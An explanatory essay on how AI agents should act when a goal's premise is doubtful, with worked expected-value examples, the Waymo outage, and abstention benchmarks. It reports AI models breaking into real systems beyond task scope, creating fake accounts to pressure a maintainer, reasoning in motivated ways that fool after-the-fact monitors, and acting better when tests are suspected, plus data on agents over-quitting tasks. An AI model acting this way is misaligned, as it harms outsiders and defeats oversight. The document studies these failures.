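Let *p* be the probability that hybrids count as native. The expected value is 40*p* − 30 for protecting, 10 − 110*p* for culling, and 4*p* − 5 for waiting. If the manager doesn't ask, the best choice is to protect when *p* is above 0.69, cull when it is below 0.13, and wait in between.

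The agent therefore has to be 69% sure that hybrids are native before protecting them, but 87% sure that they are not before culling them. Under Chow's rule, both actions would require the same confidence. An agent that acted on the likelier reading would do much worse. At *p* = 0.4 it would cull, with an expected value of −34, when waiting has an expected value of −3.4. An agent that waits until every reading agrees would act too rarely. At *p* = 0.99 it would still wait, with an expected value of −1.04, when protecting has an expected value of 9.6.

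If the warden is always right, asking is worth 7 at every *p*. Asking then beats culling when *p* is above about 0.03 and beats protecting when *p* is below 0.925. Waiting is never the best choice as long as asking is available and worth 7.

### When the mentor makes mistakes

Suppose instead that the warden errs at rate *e*, whichever reading is right, and that the manager obeys the warden. A mistake loses 110 if hybrids count as native and 40 if they don't, so asking is worth 7 − (40 + 70*p*)*e*.

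| *p* | Best action without asking | Its expected value | Asking is better if the warden errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Cull | −1 | 17% of the time |
| 0.3 | Wait | −3.8 | 18% |
| 0.5 | Wait | −3 | 13% |
| 0.7 | Protect | −2 | 10% |
| 0.9 | Protect | 6 | 1% |

Under more cautious rules, the warden must be more reliable for asking to beat waiting. If the manager compares each option's value under its worst reading, asking is worth 7 − 110*e* and waiting is worth −5, so *e* must be below 0.11. Bewley's rule is stricter still if waiting is the status quo and the manager rules out no probability. Asking must then beat waiting even if hybrids count as native, in which case waiting is worth −1, so *e* must be below 0.073.

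The manager can do better than obey every order. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot that treats orders as evidence of what a person wants, and acts on its updated estimate, never does worse on average than one that follows every order. It does strictly better when the person sometimes errs in ways that matter. At *p* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.15, a manager that obeys has an expected value of −5.3, which is worse than waiting at −2.6. If it instead protects when the warden says "protect" but only waits when the warden says "cull", its expected value is −1.5, which makes asking worthwhile. This depends on the manager knowing roughly how often the warden errs and having the right reading on its list.

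### When the probability or the proxy is doubtful

If there is no warden to ask and the manager knows only that *p* lies between 0.75 and 0.98, the lowest expected value is 0 for protecting, −2 for waiting and −97.8 for culling, so a maxmin manager protects. If the range widens to 0.5–0.98, the lowest value falls to −10 for protecting and −3 for waiting, so the maxmin manager waits. An expected-value manager that used the middle of the wider range, 0.74, would still protect. Which manager is right depends on whether the middle of the range is a meaningful estimate of *p*. This matters much less when a reliable warden is available, because asking is worth 7 throughout both ranges.

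A quantilizer uses neither readings nor probabilities. Suppose wardens have waited in 90% of comparable cases, protected in 9% and culled in 1%, and the proxy ranks culling first, then protecting. With *q* = 0.1, the manager culls 10% of the time and protects the other 90%.

| Policy | Value if hybrids count as native | Value if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the proxy | −100 | 10 |
| Quantilize with *q* = 0.1 | −1 | −26 |
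| Copy past practice | −1 | −7.1 |
| Always wait | −1 | −5 |

The quantilizer avoids the worst outcome and has a higher expected value than the proxy maximizer whenever *p* is above 0.27. But on one reading it does no better than copying the wardens, and on the other it does much worse.

### When no reading is correct

Suppose the hybrids carry a disease, and anyone who goes near them spreads it to other species. Protecting and culling are then each worth −60 and waiting is worth −10, but neither of the manager's readings takes disease into account. At *p* = 0.8, an expected-value manager without a warden protects and gets −60. So does a maxmin manager with a range of 0.75 to 0.98. The quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 also gets −60, because it never waits. It would get −20 with *q* = 0.5, and −15 if it copied past practice. Imitating the wardens more closely helps here only because they mostly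 waited.

An agent can learn the missing interpretation of its goal by asking, but only if its question leaves room for that answer. A warden who knows about the disease can't give a useful answer to "protect or cull?" because the question offers only those two options.

An unexpected answer is also a clue that the right objective may be missing from the agent's list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that an agent that assigns probabilities to several objectives works out which of them is right without considering whether any is. In their main example, a person keeps pushing a robot arm down so that it carries a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's objectives involves distance from the table. Their method adds a second unknown, β, which measures how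 closely the person's behaviour fits the robot's objectives. When β is 0, the robot treats the behaviour as random.

The same method works for the reserve. Suppose a warden orders the manager to drain the pond where the hybrids gather, which is worth −8 on both readings. Let the probability of an order be proportional to exp(β × value), and let the warden choose among draining, protecting, culling and waiting. With β = 0.2, the chance of "drain the pond" is about 2.5% on either reading, so an ordinary update only moves *p* from 0.50 to 0.49. With β = 0, which means the readings don't explain the wardens' orders at all, the chance is 25%. If the manager starts with a 5% suspicion that β = 0, one such order raises it to about 35% and a second to 84%.

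Without this check, the manager would never drain the pond, however often the wardens repeated the order, because waiting is better on both readings whatever the value of *p*. Milli and colleagues found that robots missing a feature of the goal obey less than they should, and can do worse than if they had obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience.

Bobu and colleagues tested their method on a robot arm with a short list of objectives. They warn that a longer list can explain almost any single correction tolerably well, so the robot may mistake a missing objective for a clumsy push. It would then need many varied corrections to notice the mistake, and an agent with no mentor gets no corrections.

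### What waiting costs

The −1 and −5 for waiting are per season, so they apply each season until a warden's answer arrives. At *p* = 0.9, a season's delay lowers the value of asking by an average of 1.4, from 7 to 5.6, so protecting, at 6, becomes the better choice. At *p* = 0.8, protecting is worth only 2, and asking remains better even if the answer takes two seasons. These figures assume that the right action is still worth 10 when the answer comes.

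A manager that has already asked should stop waiting when an answer becomes too unlikely. At *p* = 0.8, waiting another season loses 1.8 in value, while a correct answer would raise the value of the manager's decision from 2 to 10. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of an answer that season is above 22.5%. If a backlog pushes the chance below that, the manager should act on its own judgement.

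If a flood made waiting cost 15.4 more on both readings, waiting would not be the best action at any value of *p*. The manager would do best to protect when *p* was above 0.27 and to cull when it was below.

### Many agents asking at once

Suppose wardens answer questions from hundreds of reserves. A reliable answer is worth 13 to a manager with *p* = 0.5, since waiting is worth −3 and the right action 10. It is worth only 4 to a manager with *p* = 0.9. If a queue raises the total penalty for asking from 3 to 5, only the less confident manager should still ask.

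*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) works out the general rule for a language model that can pass questions to a queue of experts. The model should defer when the expected cost of its own error exceeds the *marginal cost of deferral*, which is the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it adds for everyone. In the experiments, an error costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each question left in the queue costs 0.03 per round. If the experts cleared every question immediately, the model should defer whenever its chance of being right was below 75%. When the experts clear a question in only 35% of rounds, the cutoff is at most about 69% and falls as the queue grows.

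The system also has to learn how reliable the model is, but it can check only the answers to questions it defers. Saketos and colleagues therefore have it assume the model is unreliable until reviews show otherwise. This matters most when the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. They had two small models answer each of a set of medical questions 20 times. When all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. A method that treated agreement as a reliable sign of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method.

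Their analysis assumes that experts are always right and that questions arrive independently, so it excludes events that make every agent ask at once. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, let the numbers of cases and reviewers vary over time. They argue that the usual fixed confidence thresholds overload reviewers at busy times and leave some avoidable errors uncorrected at quiet times. Their rule sends a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from deciding without one outweighs the congestion, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting.

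### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also asks a remote agent to confirm that it should proceed. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that the car then waits until an agent replies. The cars' goal still applied, and they had a reasonable rule for dark lights, so the case tests only the fallback of waiting for an agent's reply.

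For several hours the arrangement worked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections on already congested streets. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo adds that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled cars in some reports appears to be a count of stops rather than cars. A Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the area.

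SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People outside the company also had trouble reaching the mentors. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold to the company's hotline. A state law set a 30-second limit for such calls, starting in July 2026.

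Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that two months later the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars. That is enough if few cars need help at the same moment. If all 829 cars had asked at once and every agent had been free, each agent would have had about 12 requests. At 30 seconds a request, the last cars would have waited about six minutes. Outsiders can't easily judge how close other fleets are to this limit. None of seven driverless-car companies told a US senator how often their remote staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

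In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith questions whether pausing in a live traffic lane should count as a safe fallback. He argues that industry standards should set a minimum for the condition in which an automated car may come to rest. He also notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so agents might have had to free them in a particular order. The harm from stopping thus depends on how many cars stop. One car waiting at a junction delays a few drivers, but a few dozen can close roads that ambulances need. A designer who tested only one car at a time would underestimate this harm.

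Waymo's remedy is to have its cars request confirmation less often. An alert now warns staff of a surge in requests, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out. Cars that meet dark lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo director said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). One human decision replaces hundreds of separate confirmations. This works well when every car needs the same confirmation, though a mistaken decision would also affect every car. It also covers only the situation that staff have identified. Waymo paused its service again in November 2026 after several cars failed to cope with flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

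Asking less would help if remote agents were often wrong, and at least one has been. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport-accident investigator, NTSB. Waymo describes its agents' replies as advice that the car can reject. The car put children at risk by following this reply, when rejecting it would have meant only a short wait.

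Cars can also stop together without sending anyone a request. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu halted in Wuhan. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops, which left some passengers on an expressway. There were minor collisions but no injuries.

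### Which response suits which conditions

In San Francisco, asking was a sound policy at noon but harmful by 5 p.m., although the cars and the dark traffic lights were the same. An agent therefore needs a way to change its response as conditions change, including a time limit on waiting for an answer.

| Conditions | Favoured response | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has well-founded probabilities, and one reading is far ahead | Pursue the action with the highest expected value | A mistake that would be irreversible |
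| The readings are in real doubt, and a competent mentor can answer soon | Ask | A long queue, or a mentor who errs too often (13% of the time at *p* = 0.5) |
| No mentor is available, and waiting does little harm | Abstain | An emergency, or many agents abstaining together |
| No mentor is available, every option is risky, and the agent has only a range of probabilities | Choose by the worst case | A list of readings that leaves out something important |
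| The proxy may have failed without any sign, and past practice did little harm | Stay close to past practice, with *q* near 1 | Conditions in which past practice is itself dangerous |
| The mentor's orders make no sense on any reading | Obey if the order is reversible, and ask an open question | Evidence that the mentor is mistaken |

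## What current language-model agents do when a task's premise fails

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, takes an action such as sending an email or running a command, looks at the result and chooses the next action. Designers can give such an agent a fallback just by describing it in the instructions, but they then have to find out whether the agent uses it.

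### Permission to quit

Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested this on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. Every request was innocent but left something out, and another language model simulated the tools in ways likely to bring out mistakes. In one task, a user asks the agent to send an entire Bitcoin balance to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses, and nobody can reverse a transfer to the wrong one.

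The researchers tested 12 models, counting one twice because they ran it with and without extended reasoning. They gave each model three sets of instructions. The baseline didn't mention quitting. The second set allowed the agent to quit whenever it wanted. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any available action, or if it lacked the information to act safely, but to continue if some other action was definitely safe or if it could safely find out more. A language model then graded each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

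Permission to quit, on its own, raised safety by an average of 0.17. The specific instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. In the Bitcoin example, the baseline agent assumed that the first address was the right one. The agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but reasoned that being helpful meant completing the task, so it also chose the first address. Only the agent with the specific instruction stopped and asked. Bonagiri and colleagues call this tendency to proceed a "compulsion to act".

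The averages hide large differences between model families:

| Family | Models | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | +0.94 | −0.08 | 60% |
| GPT | 3 | +0.56 | −0.16 | 33% |
| Gemini | 1 | +0.29 | +0.06 | 19% |
| Qwen | 3 | +0.25 | −0.01 | 16% |
| Llama | 3 | +0.05 | +0.09 | 3% |

Safety scores rose by an average of 0.64 for the six proprietary models and 0.15 for the six open-weight ones. Helpfulness fell by 0.10 in the first group and rose by 0.04 in the second, so the overall drop of 0.03 understates the loss for the models that quit most. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31, about a quarter of its baseline score.

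The safety scores also favour quitting by design. A run scores 3 out of 3 if the agent makes no risky call, so an agent that quit every task immediately would get a perfect score. Most models' helpfulness scores started at only about 1 out of 3, so quitting could not lower them much. Because every task contained a hidden risk, the experiment can't show how many harmless tasks an agent with these instructions would abandon.

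The study also lacks a control condition that warns the agent about harm without permitting it to quit. The specific instruction did both, so some of the improvement may come from agents working more carefully rather than from quitting. GPT-5 quit only 17 tasks, which can account for its gain of 0.33 only if nearly all of them would otherwise have received the lowest safety score. Llama 3.3 70B never quit when it merely had permission, yet its safety score rose by 0.10, so different wording, or chance, can change a score by that much.

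GPT-5's results also suggest that frequent quitting may be a feature of weaker agents. Under the specific instruction, GPT-5 scored 2.11 for safety and 1.91 for helpfulness while quitting 12% of tasks, whereas Claude 4 Sonnet scored 2.22 and 1.03 while quitting 72%. Both models are now several generations old. Bonagiri and colleagues regard quitting as a coarse response and would like agents to choose between asking for clarification, requesting permission and stopping.

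### Questions with no good answer

In plain question answering, models also tend to answer when they should abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on questions from 20 datasets. The right response was to withhold a definite answer to some questions because they had no known answer, left out necessary details, rested on a false premise, or depended on a subjective interpretation or outdated information. Larger models were little better at this than smaller ones.

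Training models to reason at length reduced their abstention performance by 24% on average. Performance fell even in mathematics and science, where these models had received the most relevant training. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent's internal representation seemed to leave out the coin altogether. Reasoning models of this kind need training to act on what they already detect, rather than a better detector.

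### Why grading teaches guessing

A likely cause is the way developers score models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is then never the best strategy, because a guess with any chance of being right has an expected score above 0. Of the tests they examined from popular leaderboards, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests with the same all-or-nothing grading, including GPQA and SWE-bench.

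Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that guesses scores 64 on average, with 36 wrong answers, while the model that abstains scores 60 with none. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that guesses, and training that rewards the score will push a model toward guessing.

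A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, then by Chow's rule the model should answer only when its probability of being right is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). Setting *c* = *t*/(1 − *t*) therefore makes abstaining the better choice whenever that probability is below *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. In the example above, the abstaining model scores higher under any penalty greater than one ninth of a point.

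The penalty for wrong answers works only if the model's confidence reflects its accuracy reasonably well. The model also won't learn to recognize failed premises unless the test includes some. Otherwise, it learns only to abstain on hard questions. When a question has no right answer, every answer is penalized, so even a tiny penalty makes abstaining the best response, provided that the examiner marks abstention correctly.

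Agents that carry out tasks face the same incentive when they are scored only on finishing. An agent that reports a task as impossible then scores no higher than one that fails through incompetence, and an agent that finishes by a forbidden method may get full marks.

### Exercises that reached real systems

Capture-the-flag exercises often have this form. An agent must break into a target on a practice network and retrieve a piece of secret information called the flag. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found four cases in which the premise of such an exercise had failed. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, describes what each model decided:

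| Model | How it treated the situation | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that a company was real, but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional one | Attacked it without checking for permission |
| Internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped on realizing that they were real |
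| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly described the internet as simulated | Published a malicious software package, then entered a real company's database |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet analysed this in depth | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task |

None of the prompts stated which systems the models could attack, so "Get the flag" had at least two readings, one limited to the practice network and one that allowed any route. Both required the same behaviour while the network was closed. Opus 4.7 could have asked which reading was right. When Anthropic reran parts of its task with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. The research model decided to stop, but this is less reassuring because it continued the attack in most reruns. Bonagiri and colleagues' agents could always end a task by writing a final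 answer, but Opus 4.6 tried to stop and couldn't, so designers must check that a fallback is available.

Mythos 5 is the most informative case because it could interpret the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

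The model's answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though more evidence had accumulated that the internet was real.

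Calculating expected value doesn't protect against harm if the agent adjusts the probabilities to suit its plan. Anthropic once asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and the model answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. Suppose the flag is worth 1 and harming an outsider is worth −100. The plan then has an expected value of 1 − 5 = −4 at 5%, but breaks even at 1%. In cases where the model had admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, 56% of the time it claimed to be certain that there was no such risk. It stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

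Training may have encouraged this behavior, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning during reinforcement learning, but they didn't become more frequent as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks didn't directly reward it. The company identified no single root cause.

### Stating that the target is real

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident. It had deliberately given the models internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating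 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

During the task, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it attacked because of this mistake, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this in simulated reruns at the institute (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

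After the researchers added about four of the facts, the model usually said that an attack would harm a real person and fall outside the task. With all 16 added, it still attacked in every observed run. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only three of 25 runs.

This result limits what a detector can achieve, because the methods for abstaining and asking all assume that an agent will take the fallback once it finds that its goal no longer applies. Mythos 5 could state that the premise had failed but still acted as though it held. Six of the seven models compared, all except Claude Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they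 found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

Anthropic got a somewhat different result when it reran its own incident. At one decision point, evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said so from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what the model did. A single line stating outright that the system was live and on the public internet did stop every attempt to publish the package by the original route, though in 22% of those runs the model looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

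The position of the information may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's line was in the latest output, while the institute's additions were in a summary of earlier work. In another test, Anthropic reminded the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% when it had taken three. A designer who wants an agent to respect a limit should therefore repeat it just before each risky action, rather than state it once at the start of a task that may last hours.

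Järviniemi and colleagues also examined Mythos 5's reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. The model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so its presence doesn't show whether the maintainer is a human or an AI. The researchers counted 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. They interpret this as a form of motivated reasoning, probably directed at completing the task.

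Such reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact to look for reckless behaviour. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A mentor who knows a situation only from the agent's description could be misled in much the same way as the after-the-fact monitors, so the mentor needs some independent view of the facts.

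### How common the behaviour is

To find out whether the incident was a freak event, the institute ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises in which the agents had already failed several times. This table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside the exercise, and why it held back in the other runs:

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for holding back |
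|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but that rate alone is misleading. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so a more capable model with the same priorities might have gone ahead.

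The low rates of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret because these models considered that they might be in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. The newer models may have become safer, or they may behave well when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's instructions ruled out the attacks whether or not the results it saw were real. But in 89% of runs it correctly stated that they were fabricated, so its rate may overstate how often it would attack in a real setting.

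The results also depend on the set-up. In Anthropic's replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. All these figures come from security exercises with the developers' usual safeguards turned off, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The figures are good evidence that an agent can recognize a failed premise and continue anyway, but they don't measure how often deployed agents do so.

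### What developers tell their models to do

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the changes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When a request is ambiguous, the model should cover each interpretation if it can. It should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. If it expects that people would reject their own request on reflection, it should raise this with them.

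The Spec also limits how far a model may act on its best guess. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and it distinguishes a prediction of what a user would eventually choose from a choice the user has made. Under the Spec, even a model that is 95% sure of the user's considered view should tell the user what it has noticed and leave the decision to them, whereas an expected-value agent might act on that view. OpenAI gives a similar reason for not having its models pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. It wants them to follow a chain of command, consisting of the Spec and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result in a particular case.

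Under one new rule, which is directly relevant to the 2026 incidents, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or someone has described it as one. Being careful in a simulation usually wastes only a little effort, and it can prevent harm if the task turns out to be real. The rule also removes the step at which Mythos 5 went wrong, because an agent that follows it gains nothing by arguing that its surroundings are fake.

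Mowshowitz asks why the Spec's wording mentions only side effects, when an action's direct effects should count as well. This leaves a gap because an agent could regard an attack on a software maintainer as a step in the task rather than a side effect. He also finds that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance for hard cases.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz describes the constitution as emphasizing character and virtue, and the Spec as consisting of principles and rules of action. For a failure that somebody has foreseen, such as an apparent simulation that may be real, a rule has the advantage of giving the same answer however the agent interprets the evidence. If no rule covers a new kind of failure, the agent has to rely on the general dispositions its training produced.

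Either kind of document describes what a developer wants, which may differ from what a model does. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes. Mythos 5 often gave the right judgement when asked and then acted against it. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have the information about its training that they needed to check this. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning in a separate test, and it thinks this may explain some of the improvement in its newer models.
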